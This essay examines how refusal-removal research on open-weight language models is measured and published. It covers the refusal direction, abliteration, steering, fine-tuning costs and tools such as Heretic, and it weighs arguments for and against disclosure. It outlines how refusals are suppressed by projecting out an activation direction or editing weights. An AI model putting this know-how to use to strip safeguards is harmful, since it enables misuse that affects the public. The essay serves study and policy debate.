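# Publishing attack success rates for methods that remove refusals from AI models: who benefits

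## How refusals can be removed from a downloaded model

A large language model is an AI system that produces text. Companies that build chat assistants on these models train them to turn down some requests. For example, a typical assistant will decline to explain how to make a bomb. Researchers call this behaviour refusal, and it is one of the main safeguards against the misuse of capable models.

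Some research on how refusal works has also shown how to disable it. Such papers often summarize their results with an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests on which the attack worked, according to the authors' own test. People disagree about how much of this work authors should publish, and in what detail.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples they have chosen. The simplest way to teach refusal is to mix ordinary questions and answers with harmful requests and polite refusals, so that the model learns to imitate both the answers and the refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse too much, cites earlier work in which making refusals about 5% of the examples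 was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a version of this for two models that anyone can download. OpenAI trained them to reason about its written safety policies before answering. It also filtered hazardous biology out of the text they first learned from, which protects in a different way because a model can't readily repeat what it never learned.

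Models are inconsistent about which requests they answer and which they decline. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A model that reacts to the word "shoot" may refuse both. Models also make the opposite error and answer requests they should decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model refused the more menacingly worded of two requests for the same technical details about fireworks ignition, but fully answered the other.

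Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI blamed the training method, which had taught the model to judge what the user seemed to want and gave too little weight to what the answer contained. For GPT-5, they changed the reward to the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, so an unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. A model trained this way may give a general, harmless answer where an older one would have refused outright.

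### What changes when the weights are public

Everything a model has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. With a hosted model, the developer keeps those numbers on its own computers, and people use the model through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch for abuse, close accounts, add filters and quickly replace the model with a repaired version. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change.

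A developer cannot undo that kind of release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters many casual misusers but does not affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a fix. OpenAI acknowledged that a determined attacker could retrain its open models to get past refusals, and that the company could not add protections or revoke access.

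In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open-weight releases "one-directional", because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models, so this concern isn't limited to companies that keep their models closed. They add that the developer can no longer see how people use the model. But they expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from people with resources, because these models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and retrain.

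An important benefit of open weights is that independent researchers can study how refusal works inside a model. Some research on models' inner workings requires direct access to the parameters, which a chat window doesn't provide. The same access also lets anyone interfere with the model's refusals.

A white-box intervention changes a model's parameters or its internal activity, so it requires access to them. Anyone with a downloaded copy has that access and can make these changes without the developer's involvement. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, using techniques such as role-play or a string of apparent gibberish at the end of the question. It leaves the model itself unchanged. Jailbreaks can also work on hosted models, where the developer can respond with a filter or more training.

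### One direction in thirteen models

By 2024, people with access to a model's weights could already remove its refusals by fine-tuning it on examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) added an account of how refusal works inside the model.

As a model processes a request, it turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, which it revises step by step until it produces a reply. These lists are called activations, and in OpenAI's gpt-oss models each one contains 2,880 numbers. Each list can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in this space. For example, a vector that extends far in the "French" direction would indicate French text.

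Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction associated with refusal in 13 open-weight chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In outline, they took the difference between a model's average activation on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones. This difference is a vector, so it has a direction.

An arrow on squared paper can illustrate the method. The arrow goes three squares right and four squares up, and "up" represents the refusal direction. The arrow's component along that direction is its height, four. Setting that component to zero suppresses refusal and leaves an arrow that goes three squares right and none up. Adding to the component strengthens refusal, so the arrow goes three right and, say, eight up. The rightward part stays the same in both cases. A real model has thousands of other dimensions where this example has one, so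 the change can leave a great deal alone.

The researchers tested suppression on 100 harmful requests from a public test set. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. With the one direction suppressed, they refused less often and gave unsafe answers. The researchers then added the direction while the models handled 100 harmless requests, and the models began refusing those. One model, asked for the health benefits of yoga, replied that it couldn't provide the information because yoga might be dangerous.

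The second experiment is important because suppressing refusals could simply mean that the researchers had broken something refusal depends on. It is much harder to explain that way why they could also make the model refuse on demand, in reply to a question about yoga.

After suppression, most of the models also scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. Scores dropped consistently only on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes are similar to ones that models tend to refuse.

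"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" presents its result as more of an "existence proof" than a careful study of how best to find the direction, and cautions that the result might not hold for larger or proprietary models. It also leaves open what the direction means. The name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, but the model might be using it to represent something like harm or danger.

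Anyone who knows the refusal direction can use it to weaken refusal, strengthen it, or monitor it. Arditi and colleagues tracked how a gibberish string that works as a jailbreak affected a small model's activations. The string sharply reduced their component along the refusal direction, while random strings of the same length did not. The test covered only one string and one model, but it begins to explain why such attacks work.

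Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, used the finding to make refusal harder to remove. They guessed that short, formulaic apologies leave a concentrated trace in the model, which is easy to find and cut out. So they trained three models on longer refusals that describe the topic, decline, and then explain why. With the refusal direction edited out, these models still refused more than 90% of harmful test requests, while ordinary versions given the same edit refused between 13% and 21%. The models were small, with at most seven billion parameters, and the edit made the retrained ones somewhat less coherent.

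Suppressing refusals can have a good purpose. For example, a curt refusal may be especially unhelpful to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) studies how models respond to such disclosures and examines whether suppressing refusal makes models engage appropriately or merely comply.

### Temporary and lasting changes

Researchers can suppress a model's refusals through steering or abliteration. Steering alters the activations while the model is running. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that this leaves the parameters unchanged, so the model's original behavior returns as soon as the steering stops. Abliteration edits the parameters so that the model no longer produces the refusal component of its activations, which suppresses refusal permanently without ordinary retraining.

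Arditi and colleagues showed mathematically that their temporary intervention to suppress refusals and a matching edit to the model's parameters produce identical behaviour. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) credit the 2024 finding with leading to abliteration attacks.

A person who steers a model needs the refusal direction, and software to apply it, every time the model runs. An abliterated model needs neither, because the edit is saved in the model file. One person can make the edit and post the result, as a growing number have, and everyone who downloads it gets a model that rarely refuses, even if they have never heard of a refusal direction. Tse and colleagues likewise point out that when someone retrains a model for malicious ends, that single modification can reach many users.

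### Is one direction enough?

Several groups have since disputed the strong claim in the 2024 paper's title. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by a different method and found several that work independently of one another. They also found regions, which they call cones, in which every direction affects refusal. On the squared paper, a cone would be a wedge instead of a line.

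Other work distinguishes refusing a request from representing it as harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends this to a gpt-oss model, which reasons before it answers. In that model, the harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This partly answers the question Arditi and colleagues left open about what their direction means, since harm and refusal seem to be distinct, at least in these models.

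Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 varieties of refusal and related behaviour, including declining dangerous requests, declining requests too vague to answer, and declining things a piece of software cannot do. The directions were different, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any one of them had much the same effect. The model refused more of everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction changed how it refused, such as whether it moralised or said that it was only a machine. Removing directions had less uniform effects. With the safety direction gone, models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

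In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared safety refusals ("I won't") with knowledge refusals ("I don't know") and reached a compatible result. They wrote 213 sets of closely matched prompts and found that the two kinds of refusal shared most of their direction, with similarities of about 0.70 to 0.79 at the point of closest agreement. A simple classifier trained on safety refusals also identified knowledge refusals 80% to 86% of the time, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals only 58% to 63% of the time, not far above chance.

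The number of refusal directions may also depend on how a developer trained the model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the same three base models to refuse using three different methods, and the method changed how refusal worked inside the models. Training on written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful produced a distinct pattern in all three. If this holds more widely, no single number of directions applies to language models in general.

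The later studies don't overturn the 2024 experiment, which showed that changing one direction was enough to change refusal substantially, but they are evidence against the stronger claim that refusal depends on that direction alone. Most of them used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, so it is still fairly unclear how refusal is organised in the largest models.

The dispute may hardly matter to someone who only wants a model to stop refusing, because a method can suppress refusals without accounting for the whole mechanism behind them. Joad and colleagues were analysing how refusal works, but they still warned that others could use similar techniques to suppress it. A developer looking for weak points and a person trying to get around refusals may read the same paper, which raises the question of who can use such a result, and for what, when it is published with a success score.

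## How papers turn a finding about refusal into an attack score

To measure an attack success rate, researchers take a list of harmful requests and attack the model on each one. A judge, which may be a person, a word list or another AI model, marks each response 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't. The success rate is the share of responses marked 1.

The definition of attack success rate leaves researchers a lot of freedom. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the term's precise meaning varies between papers and even within them. For example, some researchers take a single response to each request, while others sample many and judge only the most promising one. Some count any response that isn't a refusal as a success, while others count only harmful answers.

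### What each score counts

Suppose someone edits a model to suppress its refusals and then sends it 100 harmful requests. The edited model refuses 20 and answers 80. Of those answers, 60 are harmful and 20 are too vague or confused to do any damage. If the judges label everything correctly, a paper could report this result in any of the following ways.

| Measure | What it counts | Figure in this example | Whose success a high figure records |
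|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (any answer) | Requests that the model answers | 80% | The attacker's |
| Attack success rate (harmful answers only) | Requests that get a harmful answer | 60% | The attacker's |
| Refusal score | Responses that contain a typical refusal phrase | 20% | The model's, since it behaved as trained |
| Safety score | Responses that a classifier labels safe | 40% | The public's, since a safe response gives nobody harmful help |
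| Residual refusal | Requests that the edited model still refuses | 20% | The developer's, since the safeguard survived the edit |

The example is invented, but the gap between 80% and 60% is realistic. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) ran a standard classifier over the responses of 32 edited models. The classifier labelled about 75% of the responses that weren't refusals as harmful.

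The refusal score and the safety score come from the 2024 experiments on the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Checking for these phrases doesn't show whether the rest of a response makes sense or contains anything harmful, so they also used Llama Guard 2, a Meta model trained to detect harmful content, to label each response safe or unsafe.

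An attack success rate describes the result from the attacker's point of view, so a high figure is an achievement and a model that keeps refusing is an obstacle. Residual refusal describes the same result from the developer's point of view, as the amount of protection left after the edit. The two figures can carry exactly the same information, in which case a reader can calculate one from the other. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) defines the attack success rate as 100% minus the refusal rate, so if a model refuses 24 requests out of 100, the attack success rate is 76%.

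### How four papers present refusal removal

The title of the 2024 paper states only a finding about how refusal works, but the abstract also proposes "a novel white-box jailbreak method". Arditi and colleagues present the method as a consequence of the finding and as evidence that safety training is brittle.

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, are more direct. Their subtitle contains the words "Refusal Suppression", and their abstract presents the method as an improvement on earlier attacks. But later in the paper they say they are investigating the mechanisms behind refusal, not proposing a new jailbreak that tailors its input to each prompt. Both descriptions are fair, because the paper contains both a way to suppress refusal and a theory of why it works.

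In the 2025 comparison of abliteration tools, Young addresses people who might want to use them. Young begins the abstract by complaining that refusal gets in the way of legitimate research, such as cognitive modelling and security analysis, then offers researchers "evidence-based selection criteria" for choosing a tool. By November 2026, Young had turned to whether newer models keep more of their refusals after an edit, a question Young says matters to attackers, defenders and anyone who audits new releases.

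Arditi and colleagues first report refusal and safety scores for their suppression test, which used requests from a public set called JailbreakBench. The experiment involved no real attacker. The researchers wanted to know whether one direction controls refusal, and they could use the two scores to test this directly.

They then made the change permanent by editing the model's weights, and changed how they measured the result. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, another public test set, and its creators' classifier, and reported attack success rates next to those of earlier jailbreaks. The permanent and temporary changes are equivalent, so the paper describes the same intervention first as an experiment on refusal and then as an attack.

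Taking the attacker's perspective also changed how Arditi and colleagues ran the test. HarmBench's rules call for each model's default system prompt, standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request. Arditi and colleagues pointed out that someone who has the weights can leave the prompt out, so they reported results both ways. On one model the success rate was 22.6% with the system prompt and 79.9% without it. For some other models the prompt made little difference. A researcher who only wanted to know what the refusal direction does might not have thought to run the test without the system prompt.

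Piras and colleagues report attack success rates almost throughout, again on the 159 HarmBench requests, but they use the scores to test a scientific theory. They propose that refusal occupies a curved region of the model's internal space, which a single direction captures poorly. If so, removing several closely related directions should suppress more refusals than removing one, and a success rate is a reasonable way to test that.

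They also found that as they removed more directions, the models' activations for harmful requests bunched together and moved closer to those for harmless ones. This supports their account of how the edit works, independently of any attack score.

The success rates are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem. The method chooses its directions by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the highest success rate on a separate set of requests. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the search, which could find an effective edit even if the theory were wrong. Attack scores generally have this problem when used to support claims about mechanism.

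The 2025 tool comparison goes furthest in treating lost refusals as a good result. Young lists eight edited models in order of attack success rate, then plots their remaining refusals against a measure of how much the edit disturbed the model's other behaviour. Young labels the corner with few refusals and little disturbance "Best" and the opposite corner "Worst". These labels make sense for someone choosing a tool, who wants a working model that answers everything, but a developer would be pleased to see a model that kept refusing after the edit.

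In the 2026 study, Young reports how often edited models still refused 972 harmful requests that were not used to make the edits. Young compares an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of models. After editing, the newer model refused anywhere from 26 percentage points less to 37 points more than its predecessor, depending on the pair and the broad type of edit.

Residual refusal needs a baseline because a newer model may refuse more requests even before it is edited. Young therefore also reports how much more or less the unedited models refused. The study's conditional refusal retention measure covers only the requests that the original model refused. If the original refused 90 requests and the edited model still refuses 30 of those, its retention is 33%. A developer can learn more from retention than from an attack success rate alone, because it separates protection that the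 edit removed from protection that the original model never had.

Even so, the 2026 study's terms mostly reflect the point of view of the person making the edit. Removal is "harder" when more refusal remains, and a model that refuses as much as it did before is a "failed edit". The study also limits how long the search for each edit may run, so its figures describe how much refusal remained after a set amount of effort. A more persistent attacker might leave less.

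All four papers contain some kind of ethics statement, but the statements vary a lot in length and emphasis:

- Arditi and colleagues ask whether their work enables new harms, and spend two paragraphs arguing that it adds little to the existing risk.
- Piras and colleagues put a single paragraph in the supplementary material. They describe their main contribution as a better understanding of refusal and of the limits of current alignment, meaning the training that is supposed to make models behave as intended.
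- In the 2025 comparison, Young discusses dual use, or the potential of the same research to help and to harm, for more than a page.
- In the 2026 study, Young needs only a few sentences, mostly about how the study handles its data.

The paper that reads most like a buyer's guide has the longest justification, perhaps because its author expected the most criticism. But four papers, two by the same person, are too few to establish a pattern.

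### The same change as defence, attack or accident

In the squared-paper example from the previous section, raising the arrow's height from four to eight would be a defence against jailbreaks, and lowering it to zero would be an attack.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) did both in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. To find out whether language models with very different internal designs represent refusal in the same way, they took a refusal direction from one model, translated it into another model's internal space, and tested whether it still worked there. They also tested each model's own direction.

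In one model, a simple jailbreak succeeded on 98% of harmful requests. When the researchers amplified the model's refusal direction, that fell to 5%, and they called the change a defence. When they removed the direction and sent plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, the attack success rate rose from 10.5% to 41.5%. They described this as jailbreaking the model. (The starting points differ because only the first test used a jailbreak.)

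Bosco and Srinivasan assume an attacker who can write prompts but can't change the weights. That attacker couldn't remove the direction, so they removed it only to confirm that it causes refusal. Arditi and colleagues removed it in essentially the same way but called this a white-box jailbreak, because they had in mind an attacker with access to the weights.

Papers that only steer models towards refusal often report the defence's success rate instead of the attack's. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports a defence success rate, which rises as a model withstands more attacks. Against an attack that had full access to the steering method, the undefended model scored 57.5% and the steered model 95.5%. If every attack that the model didn't withstand counts as a success, the same result is a fall in the attack success rate from 42.5% to 4.5%.

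A defence can get an excellent score by refusing everything, so authors need a second measure, usually the over-refusal rate (also called the false refusal rate), which is the share of harmless requests that a model turns down. When Bosco and Srinivasan amplified refusal on every request, the attack success rate was 5%, but the model also refused 86% of harmless requests that were worded alarmingly. When they amplified refusal only after a detector had flagged a request as harmful, the attack success rate was still 5%, and the model refused 12% of those harmless requests, the same as with no defence.

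They also admit that their defence does no better than a much simpler one, in which the same detector triggers a fixed refusal message. Someone who saw only the fall from 98% to 5% could easily overestimate how much the steering contributes.

*TERM* (2026), a paper on defending against jailbreaks, plots the defence success rate against over-refusal. The best position on its chart combines strong resistance to attacks with few unnecessary refusals. In the 2025 tool comparison, the best position was where the model refused hardly any harmful requests.

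Some researchers lower a model's refusals without meaning to. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits with no obvious connection to refusal, such as openness or sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree). They sent the models the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, with and without simple jailbreaks.

Steering alone typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. Steering combined with a jailbreak often raised the rate by more than 30 points. The largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50.

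Steering a model toward another trait can weaken refusal because the trait's direction may also point slightly toward or away from refusal. In five of the six models, the overlap between a trait's direction and the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how steering affected one type of jailbreak. The smallest model showed no clear relationship.

Li and colleagues then removed the refusal component from the steering vectors before applying them. Arditi and colleagues used the same operation to suppress refusal, but here it makes the steering disturb the model's refusals less. In most of the models, it reduced the average change in attack success by about 15% to 25%, so most of the side effect must come from something that this one component doesn't capture.

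Steering can also lower attack success by accident. Steering models towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made jailbreaks less successful, because that direction pointed partly towards refusal. It also made the models refuse many more harmless requests. A model steered towards prejudice would look safer if it were judged only by attack success.

Other papers also describe this kind of damage as a by-product. *Steering Externalities* (2026) borrows the economic term for harm to third parties. It traces the problem partly to steering that makes a model's internal representation of a harmful request more like that of a harmless one. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) treats the loss of safety as something engineers can reduce. Its method learns which part of a steering vector does the damage and removes that part while keeping the rest useful. Both papers are about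 well-meaning people who weaken a model's safeguards by mistake while trying to adjust its behaviour.

Two changes that both strengthen refusal, or both weaken it, can therefore get different labels, even if the arithmetic and the score are the same. Strengthening refusal is a defence when the request is harmful but a fault when the request is harmless. Weakening it is an attack only if someone intends it, and otherwise a side effect.

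### Why success rates became the common measure

AI red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, used to produce mostly descriptions of what went wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a shift towards attack success rates, which researchers now routinely use to compare systems, to check whether a safety measure helped, and to argue that one attack is better than another. Their paper focuses on prompt-based attacks and excludes those that need access to a model's weights, but the 2024 and 2025 papers on removing refusal use success rates in the same way.

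Shared benchmarks made it easy to turn a finding about refusal into an attack score. HarmBench provides the requests, a classifier to judge the responses, and a leaderboard of attacks. Arditi and colleagues tested their weight edit on models from the original HarmBench study, so they could compare their results with existing ones. Piras and colleagues used the same 159 requests and a HarmBench classifier. Li and colleagues used JailbreakBench, and Young drew on both benchmarks in 2026.

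Using the same requests and the same way of scoring them also lets researchers check each other's work. Piras and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22.6% success rate that the 2024 paper had reported for one model, but got zero, and disclosed the discrepancy in a footnote.

Authors probably report the attacker's successes because they need to compare new methods with earlier attacks. Shared benchmarks explain why so many of them test the same requests, but not why they report this measure, since Young used the same public requests to report residual refusal. The 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues supports the first explanation. They used refusal and safety scores while studying the mechanism, and switched to attack success rates when they compared their method with other jailbreaks. Researchers who propose defences have a similar reason to use the attacker's measure, since they need to show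 that an attack which used to work now fails.

Convenience is probably another reason researchers prefer success rates. A program can score thousands of responses without a human reading any, and Young chose a word list in 2025 specifically because it was fast. An automatic score can also guide the search for a better edit, as it does for Piras and colleagues, and the number a method maximises is the obvious one to report. This is an inference from how these researchers work, since none of them gives convenience as a reason.

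Reviewers' expectations are another plausible cause, but there is less evidence for them. A reviewer who sees a new way to suppress refusal will want to know how it compares with existing ones, and an author who expects that question will include a success rate in advance. None of the papers discussed here records such a request. The only clear sign of a reviewer's influence is in the 2026 study, where Young responded to review by adding several analyses, including conditional refusal retention, which measures how much of a model's original protection is left rather than how often an attack succeeds.

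## The case for publishing methods and results in full

Academic researchers and the makers of refusal-removal tools both defend full publication, but for different reasons. The researchers mostly accept that removing refusals is an attack, and argue that society is safer when people understand how it works. The toolmakers argue that someone who changes a model on their own computer isn't attacking anything.

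### Checking other people's results

Researchers can't check a success rate unless they know how it was obtained. If the rate is wrong, a developer might give up on a safeguard that works reasonably well because the reported rate is too high, or a regulator might rely on a weak one because the rate is too low.

Arditi and colleagues released their code with their 2024 paper, and Piras and colleagues later failed to reproduce one of the paper's success rates. In 2026, Young found a larger discrepancy. The makers of a removal tool had reported that a model edited with it refused none of 100 harmful requests. Young applied the same method to the same model twice, and the edited versions refused 59 and 63. Young hasn't established the cause, but a developer who had seen only the toolmakers' figure would have thought the model's refusals were much easier to remove than they were in Young's tests.

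Young also released most of the edited models from that study, partly because rebuilding them from saved settings doesn't give exactly the same result. When Young rebuilt four of them on different hardware, the number of refusals per 100 requests changed by five to nine. With the original files, other people can repeat the evaluation and test defences on exactly the same models.

These are good reasons to give the files to auditors and people who build defences, but weaker reasons to give them to everyone, because a few competent groups are enough to replicate a result.

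### Secrecy and false security

In the 2025 comparison of removal tools, Young argues that hiding flaws protects nobody, because attackers eventually find them anyway while defenders don't know what to fix. Young appeals to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Young concludes that refusal training is only a "speed bump" if anyone with a model's weights and an online tutorial can remove its refusals.

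*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers who attack and defend language technology deal with ethics. It reports that the wider cybersecurity community has largely rejected "security through obscurity", which means protecting a system by hiding how it works. Secrets are hard to keep, and people who rely on them may feel safer than they are. Secrecy also conflicts with the openness that science depends on.

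Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system's security should depend only on the secrecy of a key, which the owner can change if someone steals it. An open-weight model has no key, since everything that makes it refuse is in the file that people download. The principle is therefore a convincing criticism of any developer who relies on refusals to make such a model safe. It's less convincing as a rule about what to publish, because the model's safeguard would violate it even if nobody had ever published an attack.

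The principle is little help in deciding what to do about a weak safeguard that is already in use. Such a safeguard still slows some attackers, so removing it does some harm even if the system was never very secure. Young's claim that attackers find flaws "eventually" also allows for a delay, which can be useful if someone acts during it.

### Who has time to rebuild an attack

Suppose researchers describe an attack but don't release the code. A criminal who expects to profit from the attack may be willing to spend weeks rebuilding it. A defender who wants to test a system against it also has to rebuild it, but has alerts and incidents to handle as well. Withholding the code could therefore delay the defender more than the criminal.

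Lent and colleagues use this argument to recommend that authors release working code "when appropriate". They cite the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had exploited more than half of a set of widely abused software flaws within a day of disclosure. Defenders rarely work that fast, so code that lets them test their systems immediately could help them a lot.

The same figure also shows how quickly attackers can use a disclosure. Lent and colleagues recognise this problem. They ask authors who withhold code to explain why and to consider whether to publish the attack at all, which is more cautious than calling for everything to be published.

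Their argument also depends on who the attacker is. They write that malicious hackers "will always make time" to rebuild an attack, which is plausible for skilled criminals with a lot to gain. But removing a model's refusals might also appeal to an angry teenager or a small-time scammer who couldn't rebuild a method from a paper but might manage with ready-made code. The time defenders save may also help them less than it would with ordinary software, because nobody can repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

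### Publishing as a warning

Some researchers publish because they think the public has a false impression of how safe a model is. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes retraining a Meta model to stop refusing. Meta had invested heavily in the model's safety training, and the underlying model had been the most capable open-weight model at its release. The retraining cost less than $200 and reduced refusals from 95% to under 1% on the researchers' own set of 783 harmful requests.

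Meta had described its safety training in detail but hadn't discussed whether someone could retrain the model to undo it. Readers could easily have thought that the training would prevent misuse. Saying otherwise without evidence might not have changed many minds, so Lermen and colleagues had a good reason to run the experiment and report the result.

The online post *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* explains the aims of the paper with almost the same title. The researchers hoped to influence policymakers, the public and AI companies, and they urged Meta to reconsider releasing its powerful models. They argued that "if you can't limit the behavior, you need to limit the distribution". The paper makes the milder recommendation that developers assess the risk of this kind of retraining before deciding whether to release a model.

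But Lermen and colleagues withheld the retrained models, the training data and the exact method, because they didn't want to make the work easy for bad actors to copy. They thought the basic idea, the cost and the results would be enough to convince people, though they acknowledged that publishing even this much might inspire imitators. Their work is a good example of publishing results as a warning, and some evidence that a warning doesn't require a full method.

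Holding material back made their figures harder to check. They reported in the post that the original model refused 79% of the 783 requests, but gave the figure as 95% in the paper. An outsider could ask them for the requests and test the public original model, but couldn't test the retrained one. The main finding had other support, however, because another group had independently got similar results with smaller models at about the same time.

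Some readers of the post thought even this was too much to publish. One commenter had found the same weakness but kept quiet about it, and thought it inappropriate to draw attention to a safety problem without offering a solution. Another belonged to a team that planned to take its results privately to politicians.

A private briefing could work, but most politicians can't judge a technical claim themselves and would probably ask other experts whether it was true. Arditi and colleagues say in their ethics statement that policy should draw on a scientific consensus about the limits of current safety techniques, and it's hard to see how scientists could reach one without publishing their evidence.

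Politicians seem to notice demonstrations. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a government-supported counterterrorism research group showed abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026. Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that it was frightening how easily people could get such software on "kind of the black market". NPR pointed out that the models and tools are in fact on Hugging Face and GitHub, which are ordinary public websites. Ogles had still understood the danger, and lawmakers can see what an edited model does without knowing how to edit one.

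More technical audiences may need the details. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, published in July 2026, warns that the safeguards of every open-weight model can probably be removed. It calls for testing models' resistance to abliteration before release. These tests require working versions of the methods, so at least the testers need access to them.

### How much "already public" excuses

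Many authors also argue that their work poses little marginal risk, meaning that it adds little to the harm people can already do. Almost everyone in the debate agrees that marginal risk is what matters, but it can be hard to decide what to compare a new paper with.

Arditi and colleagues point out that people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, and say their method only "marginally lowers the bar". In the same paragraph, they say it's simpler than fine-tuning and costs less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. It also doesn't require examples of harmful answers. The under-$200 budget from 2023 included the cost of creating such examples, so the two amounts aren't directly comparable, but the newer method is clearly easier.

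In 2024, it was already public knowledge that refusals could be removed, but this easier method was new. Its added risk depends on how many people the old method had deterred. The old method probably hadn't deterred an expert with $200 to spend, but it might have deterred someone who didn't know how to assemble a training set.

Arditi and colleagues also say that the risk from the models of the time may be relatively low, though it could soon become significant. This is a weak defence of publication, because the method stays public as models improve. In May 2026, NPR reported that open-weight models were less than a year behind the most advanced closed ones.

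Later authors could treat the 2024 method as already public. In 2025, Young argued that comparing four existing tools gives a determined adversary "no additional capability", since the tools, tutorials and many edited models were already online. But Young also says that researchers had been choosing tools by anecdote and trial and error, and offers the comparison as a better guide. If it saves a researcher time, it should save an adversary time too. Young's claim also covers only determined adversaries, and a guide is probably most useful to people who would otherwise have given up.

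By 2026, Young was making a narrower claim. The ethics statement says only that comparable models were available, "not that they are equally effective". Young found that other people had already published versions of nine of the ten original models Young had edited, with refusals removed, but tested their versions of only five.

For the tenth model, Young couldn't find a public version without refusals, but released edited versions anyway. People who want to download them must log in and share their contact details, and the site then approves them automatically. Young admits that this doesn't limit who can get the files. Young withheld the edited versions of another model because its licence might forbid sharing them. Young also kept all the models' answers to harmful requests private.

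Any one of these authors may be right that a single paper changed very little, but many small changes can add up to a large one. If each author compares a new method only with the one before, nobody takes responsibility for their combined effect. In 2023, removing refusals from a large model took skill and a couple of hundred dollars. Free software now automates the process.

Piras and colleagues offer a different reassurance. They acknowledge that their method simplifies earlier ones, but say the danger is limited because an attacker needs full access to a model's parameters and internal activity. This requirement protects hosted models, but it hardly limits who can attack the eight models they tested, because anyone can download those and get full access. They conclude that the scientific insight outweighs the remaining risk, but don't explain how they weighed the two.

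### Removing refusals as a user's choice

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann develops Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration and that he describes as "censorship removal". He told NPR that an AI model is a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine. People can use it in many ways, and he calls criminals' use of it "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools".

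Weidmann objects that a "very small set of entities", the big AI companies, decides what is acceptable, which he says creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. He is working to keep Heretic available even if sites such as Hugging Face take down abliterated models.

If Weidmann is right, "attack success rate" is a misleading name for a measure of how well someone has changed the behavior of software they downloaded to their own computer. There would then be no more reason to withhold the results than to withhold reviews of any other program.

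This argument is strongest when the refusals are hard to defend. One of the four tools Young compared in 2025 began as a way to remove censorship from Chinese language models. Many people who would be alarmed by a model that explains how to make explosives would welcome one that discusses politics freely.

Some researchers share the concern about who sets the rules. In an episode of Frauke Kreuter and Christof Horn's *Digdeep Podcast* (2026), Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann discuss whether AI regulation could become a tool for censorship. The worry is that mechanisms meant to protect people from misinformation and harmful content could also control what they can find out. As more people get their information from AI, whoever decides what models may say gains more influence over public debate.

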